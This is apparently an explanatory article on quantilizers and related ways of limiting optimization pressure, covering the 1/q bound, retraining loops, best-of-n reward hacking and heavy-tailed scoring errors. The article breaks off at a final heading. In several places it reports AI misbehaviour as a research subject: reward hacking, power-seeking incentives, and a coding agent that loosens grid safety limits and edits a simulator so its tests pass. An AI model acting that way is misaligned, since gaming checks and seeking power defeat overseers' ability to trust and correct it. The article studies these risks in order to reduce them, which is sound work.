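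Taylor was concerned with capable systems whose instructions leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard for whether it causes a crash. Another system, told to reduce cancer rates, might do so by increasing the rate of some other deadly illness. People who work on cancer would hardly ever do that, and a quantilizer relies on this fact for safety.

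### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer needs a proxy U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a trusted reference distribution D, called the base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the actions by U, with the best first.
2. Go down the list until the actions' combined probability under D reaches q.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, giving action a the probability D(a)/q.

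If the last action would take the total past q, it gets only the remaining probability. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero probability under D.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then:

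Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

Step 3 guarantees the inequality for single actions, a probability-ratio bound like the one in randomized response. Multiplying it by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the inequality for the expected cost. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, whichever actions are costly.

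Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions, and a human would take each equally often. The actions' proxy scores run from 0.1 to 100 in equal steps. The action with the top score is an exploit that does 1,000 points' worth of harm, while the other 999 do no hidden harm.

| Rule | Actions it picks from | Average proxy score | Chance of the exploit | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
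| Imitation (q = 1) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 95 | 1% | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 99.6 | 10% | 100 | about 0 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | −900 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 5 points to the proxy score but 90 to the hidden harm. The best q here is about 0.14. The designers would need to know the average hidden harm of the base distribution to find it, and they usually don't.

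The bound also limits only the average harm, so it is weak protection against a harm that must never happen. When the 0.1-quantilizer picks the exploit, it causes the full 1,000 points of harm. Over 100 separate choices, it has a 63% chance of picking the exploit at least once, compared with about 10% for imitation.

### Why penalties don't give the same guarantee

Suppose designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the base distribution. Taylor also proved that, among all rules whose expected cost is at most k/q in the worst case, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

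Suppose an adversary sees the rule and then decides where to put the hidden harm. An action with probability D(a) under the base distribution can carry harm of k/D(a) without pushing the average harm under D above k. The adversary puts all the harm on the action whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor. If that action is r times as likely as it is under D, the expected harm is r·k. To keep the worst case at k/q, a rule must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. Within that limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score because it raises the probability of the best action by the full factor of 1/q, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

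An online discussion, *Explained simply quantilizers*, treats this theorem, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, as the important part of Taylor's work. Chatbot developers already apply the general idea by penalizing the model during training for moving away from an earlier version.

Some penalties give no such guarantee. Suppose an agent picks the single action with the highest value of:

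U(a) + λ · log D(a)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for unusual actions. In the example above, humans take all 1,000 actions equally often, so the penalty is the same for each and the agent picks the exploit every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the possible loss has no limit when actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel. Each exact angle then has zero probability under D, so a huge hidden loss at one angle would not affect the human average.

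A penalty on the whole distribution of actions works better because it makes the choice random. With a uniform base distribution, it gives the temperature formula, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). At a temperature of 10, this rule picks the exploit about 1% of the time, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. But if the exploit's proxy score were 200 instead of 100, the rule would pick it more than 99% of the time. The quantilizer would still pick it 1% of the time, because it uses only the order of the scores.

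A more basic worry is that a smart agent would remove its own randomness, because randomizing never raises its proxy score. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* addresses this objection and argues that an agent can be built on principles that would keep it randomizing however smart it became. The adversary in Taylor's theorem suggests one such principle, which is to limit the worst-case cost. An agent that follows it has a reason to randomize, since any fixed action in the example could have a cost of 1,000, while the 0.1-quantilizer's average cost is never above 10.

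### Finding a base distribution to trust

Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything a sensible person might do. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text instead. The designer asks the model how a good person would carry out a task, draws many answers, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top of the ranking. Best-of-n, which always returns the top answer, approximates this.

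The essay questions the results. The model might write in the voice of someone who only believes they are good, or of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist, and heavier selection makes such unlikely voices more common. It also takes more computation, since picking from the top tenth requires about 10 candidates and picking from the top thousandth requires about 1,000. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. One reply argues that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all. Taylor's theorem supports that claim, but the reply also describes an unsafe training distribution as the more important problem.

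An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do its job. MIRI notes in its announcement that a quantilizer can avoid this if the base distribution makes such delegation rare. If a human would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

A quantilizer offers much less protection when its base distribution is uniform. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies agents that pursue different outcomes when engineers swap their goals. The paper shows that, for most goals, they tend to choose from the larger set of outcomes, which usually means staying active and keeping options open. The result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution as well as maximizers.

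One example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The player can die by running into a ghost, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to rank these outcomes, a maximizer dies under the two that put death first and survives under the other four. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks between the top two outcomes with equal probability. It always survives if death ranks last and has an even chance of surviving otherwise. No ranking makes it more likely to die than to survive, so choosing at random does not remove the tendency to stay alive.

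In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner's theorem supports a weaker claim, because it covers how many goals create such incentives, not which goals engineers will choose. It also applies less strongly to a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour. If people rarely seize control, a quantilizer that makes only one decision is at most 1/q times as likely to do so.

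### Many decisions in a row

The protection weakens when a quantilizer makes a series of separate decisions. At each decision, the quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as likely as a human to take a particular action, so it can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely to take a particular sequence of T actions. Suppose a fraud takes five steps, and a human would take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others. The human would complete the fraud once in 10 billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer could take each step up to 10% of the time and complete the fraud once in 100,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often.

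This growth affects only harms that depend on a combination of actions. If each decision does its own hidden harm, regardless of the others, the harms simply add up and the total is at most 10 times the human's.

Designers can avoid the problem by having the system choose among whole plans, so the 1/q bound covers all five steps together. They then need a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to many-step decision problems in which the reward contains an unknown penalty. It assumes a form of independence between costs and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

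### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

The 1/q bound assumes that the proxy never understates how good an action is. Carey removes this assumption by writing the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. The best guarantee then depends on what the hidden part can be.

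| Hidden part of the reward | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit either way | Imitator only |

Hidden benefits are a problem because they can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally likely actions, one has a hidden benefit of a million and another a hidden harm of a million. The average is zero, so the human record looks harmless. If the harmful action falls in the top tenth by proxy score and the beneficial one doesn't, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average hidden harm of 10,000 per decision. This harm grows without limit as the hidden benefit and harm grow equally larger. An imitator takes both actions equally often, so its average stays at zero.

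Even small hidden benefits weaken the bound. If human behaviour, the base distribution, loses at most 1 on average and no action has a hidden benefit above 5, a 0.1-quantilizer can lose up to 55 on average, compared with 10 if there are no hidden benefits. The loss reaches 55 when the top tenth of human behaviour, from which the quantilizer chooses, loses 55 on average and the other nine-tenths has the full benefit of 5, which offsets most of that loss in the overall average.

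### Experiments in games

Carey tested quantilizers in three games by giving agents a faulty proxy and scoring them on something else.

| Game | Proxy | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
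| Video Pinball | Score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned by imitating the human games that scored best on the proxy. All of them did better than the maximizers on the designer's real goal. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed a result.

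Carey notes that real quantilizers see only a sample of human behaviour and learn to copy it imperfectly. The sample in this case was only 380 pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games. Lowering q therefore also leaves the system with less to learn from, a drawback that the 1/q bound doesn't reflect.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* deals with errors in the reward signal. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. An ordinary learner would stay in the shower forever. The paper's quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with a reported reward above some threshold, and stays there.

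Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a fraction f of states report false ones. The theorem assumes that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction √f of all states have a true reward of 1 − √f or more. If the threshold is 1 − √f, false states make up at most f/√f = √f of those that pass. The robot therefore gets a reward of at least 1 − √f with a probability of at least 1 − √f, which gives:

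average true reward ≥ (1 − √f)²

If one state in 1,000 is false, the robot gets at least 0.94 on average. Under the same conditions, an ordinary learner can lose almost everything.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

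| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner with 10% random moves | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learner using the temperature formula | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A 10% exploration share gave almost no protection, because the learner returned to the false tile after each random move. The quantilizer did far better in most cases, but it was unpredictable because it usually settled on one tile per run and so tended to get either nearly 0.9 or nearly nothing. Its result of 0.05 is odd, since both thresholds should let through the same tiles and a fair draw between one goal tile and the false one would average 0.45. The program evidently did not draw fairly in that case.

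How much proxy reward a quantilizer gives up depends on how much more the exploit earns than the intended behavior. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finish the race. This earned only about 20% more points than winning, so according to the paper, a quantilizer could probably give up about 20% of the score and then choose among a wide range of winning strategies.

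### When outputs become the next base distribution

All of these results hold the base distribution fixed. If a company trains each new model on the outputs of the last one, the protection wears away. Suppose the first quantilizer picks from the top half of human actions. The second takes that half as its base distribution and picks from the top half of it, which is the top quarter of what humans do. In general, if the proxy ranks actions the same way every time:

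k rounds at q = one round at q^k

Ten rounds at one half select the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution. In the example with 1,000 actions, the average hidden cost is 2 after one round and 32 after five. After ten, only the exploit is left, and the cost is 1,000, the same as for a maximizer. Yet no round makes any action more than twice as likely as it was in that round's base distribution, so an auditor who compares each model only with its predecessor would find nothing wrong.

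If the proxy changes between rounds, the selections may partly cancel out, but the only limit that still holds in general is (1/q)^k.

In practice, AI outputs usually make up only part of the new base distribution. Suppose a company runs an AI adviser on family disputes. The base distribution is advice written by people, and the adviser picks at random from the half that users rate highest. One in 1,000 human answers tells readers to cut off all their relatives, and these answers get the highest ratings because they take the reader's side. Every year, the company collects new human advice and retrains the adviser on it. A share m of this advice comes from people who repeat what the adviser told them, and the rest is what people would have written anyway.

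Let R be the number of times likelier the adviser is to give the harmful answer than people originally were. After the next round, it is:

new R = ((1 − m) + m · R) / q

The expression in brackets is how common the answer has become in human advice, and dividing it by q accounts for the new selection. The table shows how often the adviser gives the harmful answer after ten rounds at q = 1/2.

| Share of human advice that repeats the adviser | Harmful answers after ten rounds |
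|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% |

If m is smaller than q, R never exceeds (1 − m)/(q − m), which is 3 when q is 0.5 and a quarter of the advice is copied. If m is equal to q or larger, R keeps growing until the harmful answer can't become any more common. Stronger selection therefore requires data with less copied advice. A 0.01-quantilizer is stable only if less than 1% of its base distribution repeats its own earlier outputs, which would be hard to ensure with advice collected from the web. The formula also assumes that people repeat all answers equally often. If they prefer to repeat the highly rated ones, the harmful answer spreads faster.

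The company could keep an archive of advice from before the adviser existed and use it as a permanent base distribution. This restores the original bound, but the archive gradually goes out of date. Someone asking about a new custody law would get advice based on the old one. The company could add recent advice from people who had not used the adviser, if it could find them.

Some researchers have considered using this loop deliberately. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one commenter describes feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for a pretty good biologist rises over time. The designers could then keep asking for pretty good research and get increasingly good results. The essay's author objected that there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

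### Capable agents with imperfect objectives

Quantilizers are useful only if strong optimization of an imperfect proxy is dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves a theorem that gives conditions under which it is. The paper considers agents with consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. The designers fix the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

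Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the results of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything to suit that goal.

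In one example, a power company uses a coding agent to run the software for its grid. The proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is then at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get any of its changes accepted.

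The theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × K

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. K measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The factor 1/p arises because the designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to describe enough safe outcomes for the agent to find one it can reach. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

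The conclusion depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose true rewards have a maximum of 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and both p and the figure for an arbitrary goal are one in a million. K is then about 9 bits, and the minimum is 9 million bits, or roughly 1.1 megabytes. A company could easily supply that much text, which is about the length of two novels. The theorem is alarming only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer than in this example or much harder to reach.

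It also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People's preferences have more structure than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

Their case for limited optimization pressure rests on another theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now picks a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes:

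λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P, P₀)

P₀ is an even mixture of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing, and KL is a standard measure of how far P has moved from P₀. The weight λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the agent stays at P₀ and is useless but harmless. Under the theorem, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than P₀, however few bits the designers can supply. The main condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

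This supports the general idea behind quantilizers but gives designers little practical help. It proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist but provides no method for finding them, and the improvement may be tiny.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraining an agent limits its value. They suggest that designers could instead keep updating the proxy as they see what the agent does. Getting the proxy right at the start would then matter less, but this would create a feedback loop if the agent's behaviour influenced what the designers said they wanted.

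Retraining also weakens the kind of restraint described in Goldilocks' Law. The best P is proportional to P₀ × e^(λ × proxy reward). If this P is the starting point for another round with the same proxy and the same λ, the exponent doubles, so k rounds at pressure λ are equivalent to one round at pressure kλ. A company that found the right pressure and then retrained on the agent's behaviour nine more times would end up applying ten times that pressure.

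## Choosing among a language model's candidate answers

When a language model's normal answers serve as the base distribution, the rule for picking one of several scored candidates sets the optimization pressure. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Engineers can change this rule, and therefore the pressure, at any time without retraining the language model.

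### Best-of-n and reward hacking

The simplest rule is best-of-n, which draws n candidate answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The score is a proxy for quality, so an answer can win because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a badly inflated score. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls.

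*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. Let x be the percentile, from 0 to 1, of an answer's proxy score among everything the language model might write. Real quality is proportional to x^12 · (1 − x), scaled so that the best answer is worth 1. Quality rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. With n candidates, the average quality is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

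| Candidates | Average proxy percentile | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 93 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 99.5 | 0.15 |

With 200 candidates, users get worse answers than if the company had returned the first draft. Trained reward models can fail in the same way. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-n results in that experiment got worse beyond 16 candidates.

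### The limit that best-of-n shares with a quantilizer

Suppose the model gives a particular answer with probability p in a single draw. Best-of-n can return that answer only if it appears among the n candidates, which has probability at most n·p. An answer is therefore at most n times as likely under best-of-n as in a single draw. A 1/n-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1/n of the model's answers, has the same limit.

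Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this limit to bound the harm a faulty reward model can do. Suppose the reward model misjudges 1% of pairs of answers drawn from the language model. If it picks the best of 16 answers, its pick scores higher than an ordinary answer 94% of the time. Picking from 16 makes no answer more than 16 times likelier, so misjudged pairs can make up at most 16% of these comparisons, and the pick is actually better at least 78% of the time. With 100 candidates, misjudged pairs could make up all of the comparisons, so this reasoning gives no guarantee.

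Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N candidates and return one at random from the top N/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 16, the guaranteed win rate in this example is about 81% however large N becomes, but engineers still have to choose M. They also prove that best-of-N does about as well when N is well chosen, and they expect best-of-N to remain the standard method unless engineers need to increase N safely.

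The two rules differ in how far they move the model on average. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a new distribution P with a base distribution Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new rule makes the answers it gives. A 1/16-quantilizer makes every answer it can give 16 times likelier, so its divergence is ln 16. Best-of-16 makes only the top answer 16 times likelier, and its divergence is ln 16 − 15/16. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the best-of-16 formula is, strictly speaking, an upper limit on the true divergence.

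| | Best-of-16 | 1/16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 16 times | 16 times |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| Average proxy percentile | 94 | 97 |

The quantilizer gets a higher proxy score than best-of-n for the same worst-case limit, but a lower score for the same divergence. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1.84 nats picks from the top 16% of answers, so its average percentile is 92.

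The worst-case limit matters more if the reward model's errors are concentrated among its highest scores, as in Khalaf and colleagues' example. Picking at random from the top seventh of answers gives an average proxy percentile of 93, the same as best-of-13, but an average quality of 0.80 instead of 0.68. Quality falls from 0.30 to zero within the top 1% of answers, and best-of-13 returns one of these answers 12% of the time, compared with 7% for the random pick. Best-of-13 also returns an answer from below the top seventh 13% of the time. But if the reward model had been accurate across the whole scale, best-of-200 would have reached the 99.5th percentile on average, while the random pick would have stayed at the 93rd.

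### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and then picks one by lottery, with a chance that rises with its score:

chance of candidate i = e^(β · score of i) / sum of e^(β · score) over all n candidates

The sharpness β controls how strongly the rule favors higher-scoring candidates. At β = 0, every candidate has the same chance, so the rule is equivalent to taking the model's first answer. As β grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. The rule is the temperature formula applied to a short list of candidates, with β equal to one divided by the temperature.

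Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table compares the average quality in two cases, one where all the scores are right and one where the top answer is really worth only 0.3.

| Sharpness | Chance of the top answer | Quality if scores are right | Quality if the top score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| No lottery | 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

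Lowering the sharpness from "no lottery" to 5 gains 0.18 when the top score is wrong and loses 0.08 when it is right, so it is worthwhile only if top scores are this misleading more than about 29% of the time. Lowering it further to 0 makes the result worse in both cases, because the lottery then gives the worst answer the same chance as the others.

Soft best-of-n also has a worst-case limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, a formula in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that no answer can become more than this many times likelier:

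n · e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

With 100 candidates and β = 2, the limit is about 7, and adding more candidates can never raise it above e², or about 7.4. At β = 8, the limit is about 97, only slightly below the limit of 100 for ordinary best-of-n. A lottery with a high β therefore offers little more protection than picking the top answer.

### Finding the right amount of pressure

Khalaf and colleagues try to prove that as n grows in best-of-n, real quality can only keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the top 10% and the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%. The chance of returning a good answer then rises from 9% with one candidate to 70% with 20, falls to 10% with 1,000, and rises again to nearly 100% with 100,000.

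The result does hold if quality has a single peak along the proxy scale. If that peak lies below the top score, reward hacking is inevitable once n is large enough, and there is one best value of n. Khalaf and colleagues find it with a method called HedgeTune, which uses a sample of answers with both proxy scores and real quality scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which a slight increase would neither raise nor lower average quality. In the example with x^12 · (1 − x), the solution is about 12.5, so 12 or 13 candidates are best.

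HedgeTune can also set the sharpness, β, of soft best-of-n, although the single-peak result does not cover that method and the calculation is less stable. To avoid tuning both n and β, Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of candidates. If proxy scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

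All of this requires knowing the real quality of the sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time check by a language model acting as judge, or by a better reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The setting is then only as good as the judge. If the goal is to serve people's long-term interests, an expensive model trained on their immediate preferences may make the same mistakes as the cheaper one.

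They tested the methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy misleading for the highest-scoring summaries. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft best-of-n at its best setting beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with about 50 or more candidates.

In a more realistic test, small reward models were trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for real quality. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse when a quarter of the training labels were wrong and when there were fewer labels. Well-tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same peak quality as best-of-n, then stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. Some reward models made answers worse from the start, and the best setting for those was to ignore the scores and choose at random.

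Retraining multiplies the selection pressure, as it does with quantilizers. Several research groups have trained models to produce the winning answers directly. If such a model reproduces the results of best-of-16 and a company then applies best-of-16 to it, the effect is the same as applying best-of-256 to the original model. In the example, average quality falls from 0.67 after the first round to 0.12 after the second.

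### When scoring errors are extreme

When chatbot developers penalize a model for moving away from its original version, they usually measure the distance with KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still too common to ignore.

Suppose the original model produces a certain glitch once in a million answers, and the reward model gives the glitch a million points instead of the usual one or less. A new model that produces the glitch once in a thousand answers gains about 1,000 points per answer on average, though its answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.006 nats, about a thirtieth of the figure for best-of-2, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. The KL penalty is therefore very small. A probability-ratio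 bound of 16 would have limited the glitch to 16 answers in a million.

Even a quantilizer may bring little benefit under such errors. Kwa and colleagues also consider a rule that accepts any answer scoring above a minimum. If errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to real quality, and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, the average quality of accepted answers eventually falls back to the original model's average as the minimum rises. For example, suppose 1% of answers are excellent and worth 10 points, the rest are worth nothing, and the reward model adds an error that exceeds e points with probability 0.2/e.

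| Minimum score | Answers that pass | Excellent answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 34% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Choosing at random from the top 3% works well here, but choosing from the top 1% loses nearly all of the benefit. An excellent answer adds only 10 points, so almost every answer that scores above 20 does so because of an error. The 1/q bound still holds, but it only limits harm and doesn't guarantee improvement.

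With light-tailed errors, by contrast, stricter selection can keep improving quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also found that the highest-scoring text from an automated search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model while barely raising the score. They warn that later reward models may have heavier tails, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

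Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution varies by question. They use "heavy tail" in a different sense, to describe questions where many candidates score close to the maximum. Selecting more aggressively for high scores then gains little, and scoring errors can easily determine which one is chosen. But when high scores are rare, a cautious rule will often miss the one outstanding answer.

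Their method estimates from the candidates' scores which situation applies and adjusts the lottery to match. They tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n both eventually led to reward hacking. A more cautious lottery, in which a candidate's chance of being chosen rises linearly with its score, avoided hacking but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the cautious lottery and did not decline afterward. Its estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates.

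### A robot with 75 possible moves

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on a simulated robot. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A separate simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a formula scored the prediction for safety and progress.

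The researchers gave this second simulator one of three deliberate faults. It misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres in each direction, made the robot's arm respond too weakly, or made it respond too strongly. They ran 60 cases ten times each and counted how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule. With no selection, it did so 43.8% of the time and broke a rule in 10.3% of runs. The table gives the results with 75 candidates.

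| Fault | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, best soft setting | Rule broken, top score | Rule broken, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Weak response | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Strong response | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

For the two faults in the arm's response, the best soft-selection settings were 8 to 9 points better than no selection. A very soft setting lost most of that gain because it made little use of the scores. No single setting was best for both measures under every fault. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation.

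The evidence that soft selection beats picking the top score is weaker than it looks in the table. With 600 runs per setting, the standard error of a difference between two settings is nearly 3 points if the runs are independent, so a lead of about 4 points could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same results. The gain of 8 to 9 points over no selection is much harder to explain by chance.

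Reward hacking was clear in some individual tasks. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the simulator misplaced objects, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

A safety filter did not solve the problem. For a set of saved decisions, the researchers discarded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted would break a rule. Picking the best of the remaining movements still led to an unsafe choice 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Having more candidates gave more chances to pick a movement that was dangerous in a way the simulator missed.

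### What the lottery gives up

Random selection makes no distinction between deserved and inflated high scores, so each increase in randomness gives up some real improvement along with the false. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, measured this loss on school mathematics problems. They had one small language model write up to 200 solutions to each problem and four models score them. They then used 200 problems with known answers to work out how much weight to give each model's score.

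Using the same weights, the researchers compared a lottery with always taking the top solution. The lottery was less accurate whichever model wrote the solutions. The gap was widest for a model that scored 60.1% with the lottery and 62.8% without it, and narrowest for one that scored 83.9% with it and 84.3% without it. Once the researchers had corrected the scores against known answers, too little false improvement remained for the lottery to remove.

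This suggests that a company with reliable information about real quality should first use it to correct the proxy. Wang and colleagues' method can even give a scorer negative weight. In a test with multiple-choice questions about pictures, they made a proxy that usually favored wrong answers, and the method learned to count its recommendations against an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also keeps best-of-n without a lottery, but discounts uncertain scores.

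But corrections can fail when conditions vary. Khattar and colleagues tried Wang and colleagues' approach on the robot, fitting new weights for safety and progress on three tasks and testing them on the other 57. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly.

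## Varied answers from chatbots

A chatbot's answer depends partly on chance, even without any selection by score. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next word at random. Each word's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature), the same formula as in a choice among actions, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random.

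Suppose a model has written "The soup was" and has three choices for the next word. It gives "hot" a score of 2, "salty" 1 and "purple" 0.

| Temperature | hot | salty | purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

According to *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025), companies typically choose a temperature between 0 and 1, which favours the most likely words. Many also exclude unlikely words. A common rule, top-p, keeps only the most likely words that together reach a chosen probability. With a limit of 90%, the model in the example could write "hot" or "salty" at a temperature of 1, but never "purple".

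### Similar answers despite the randomness

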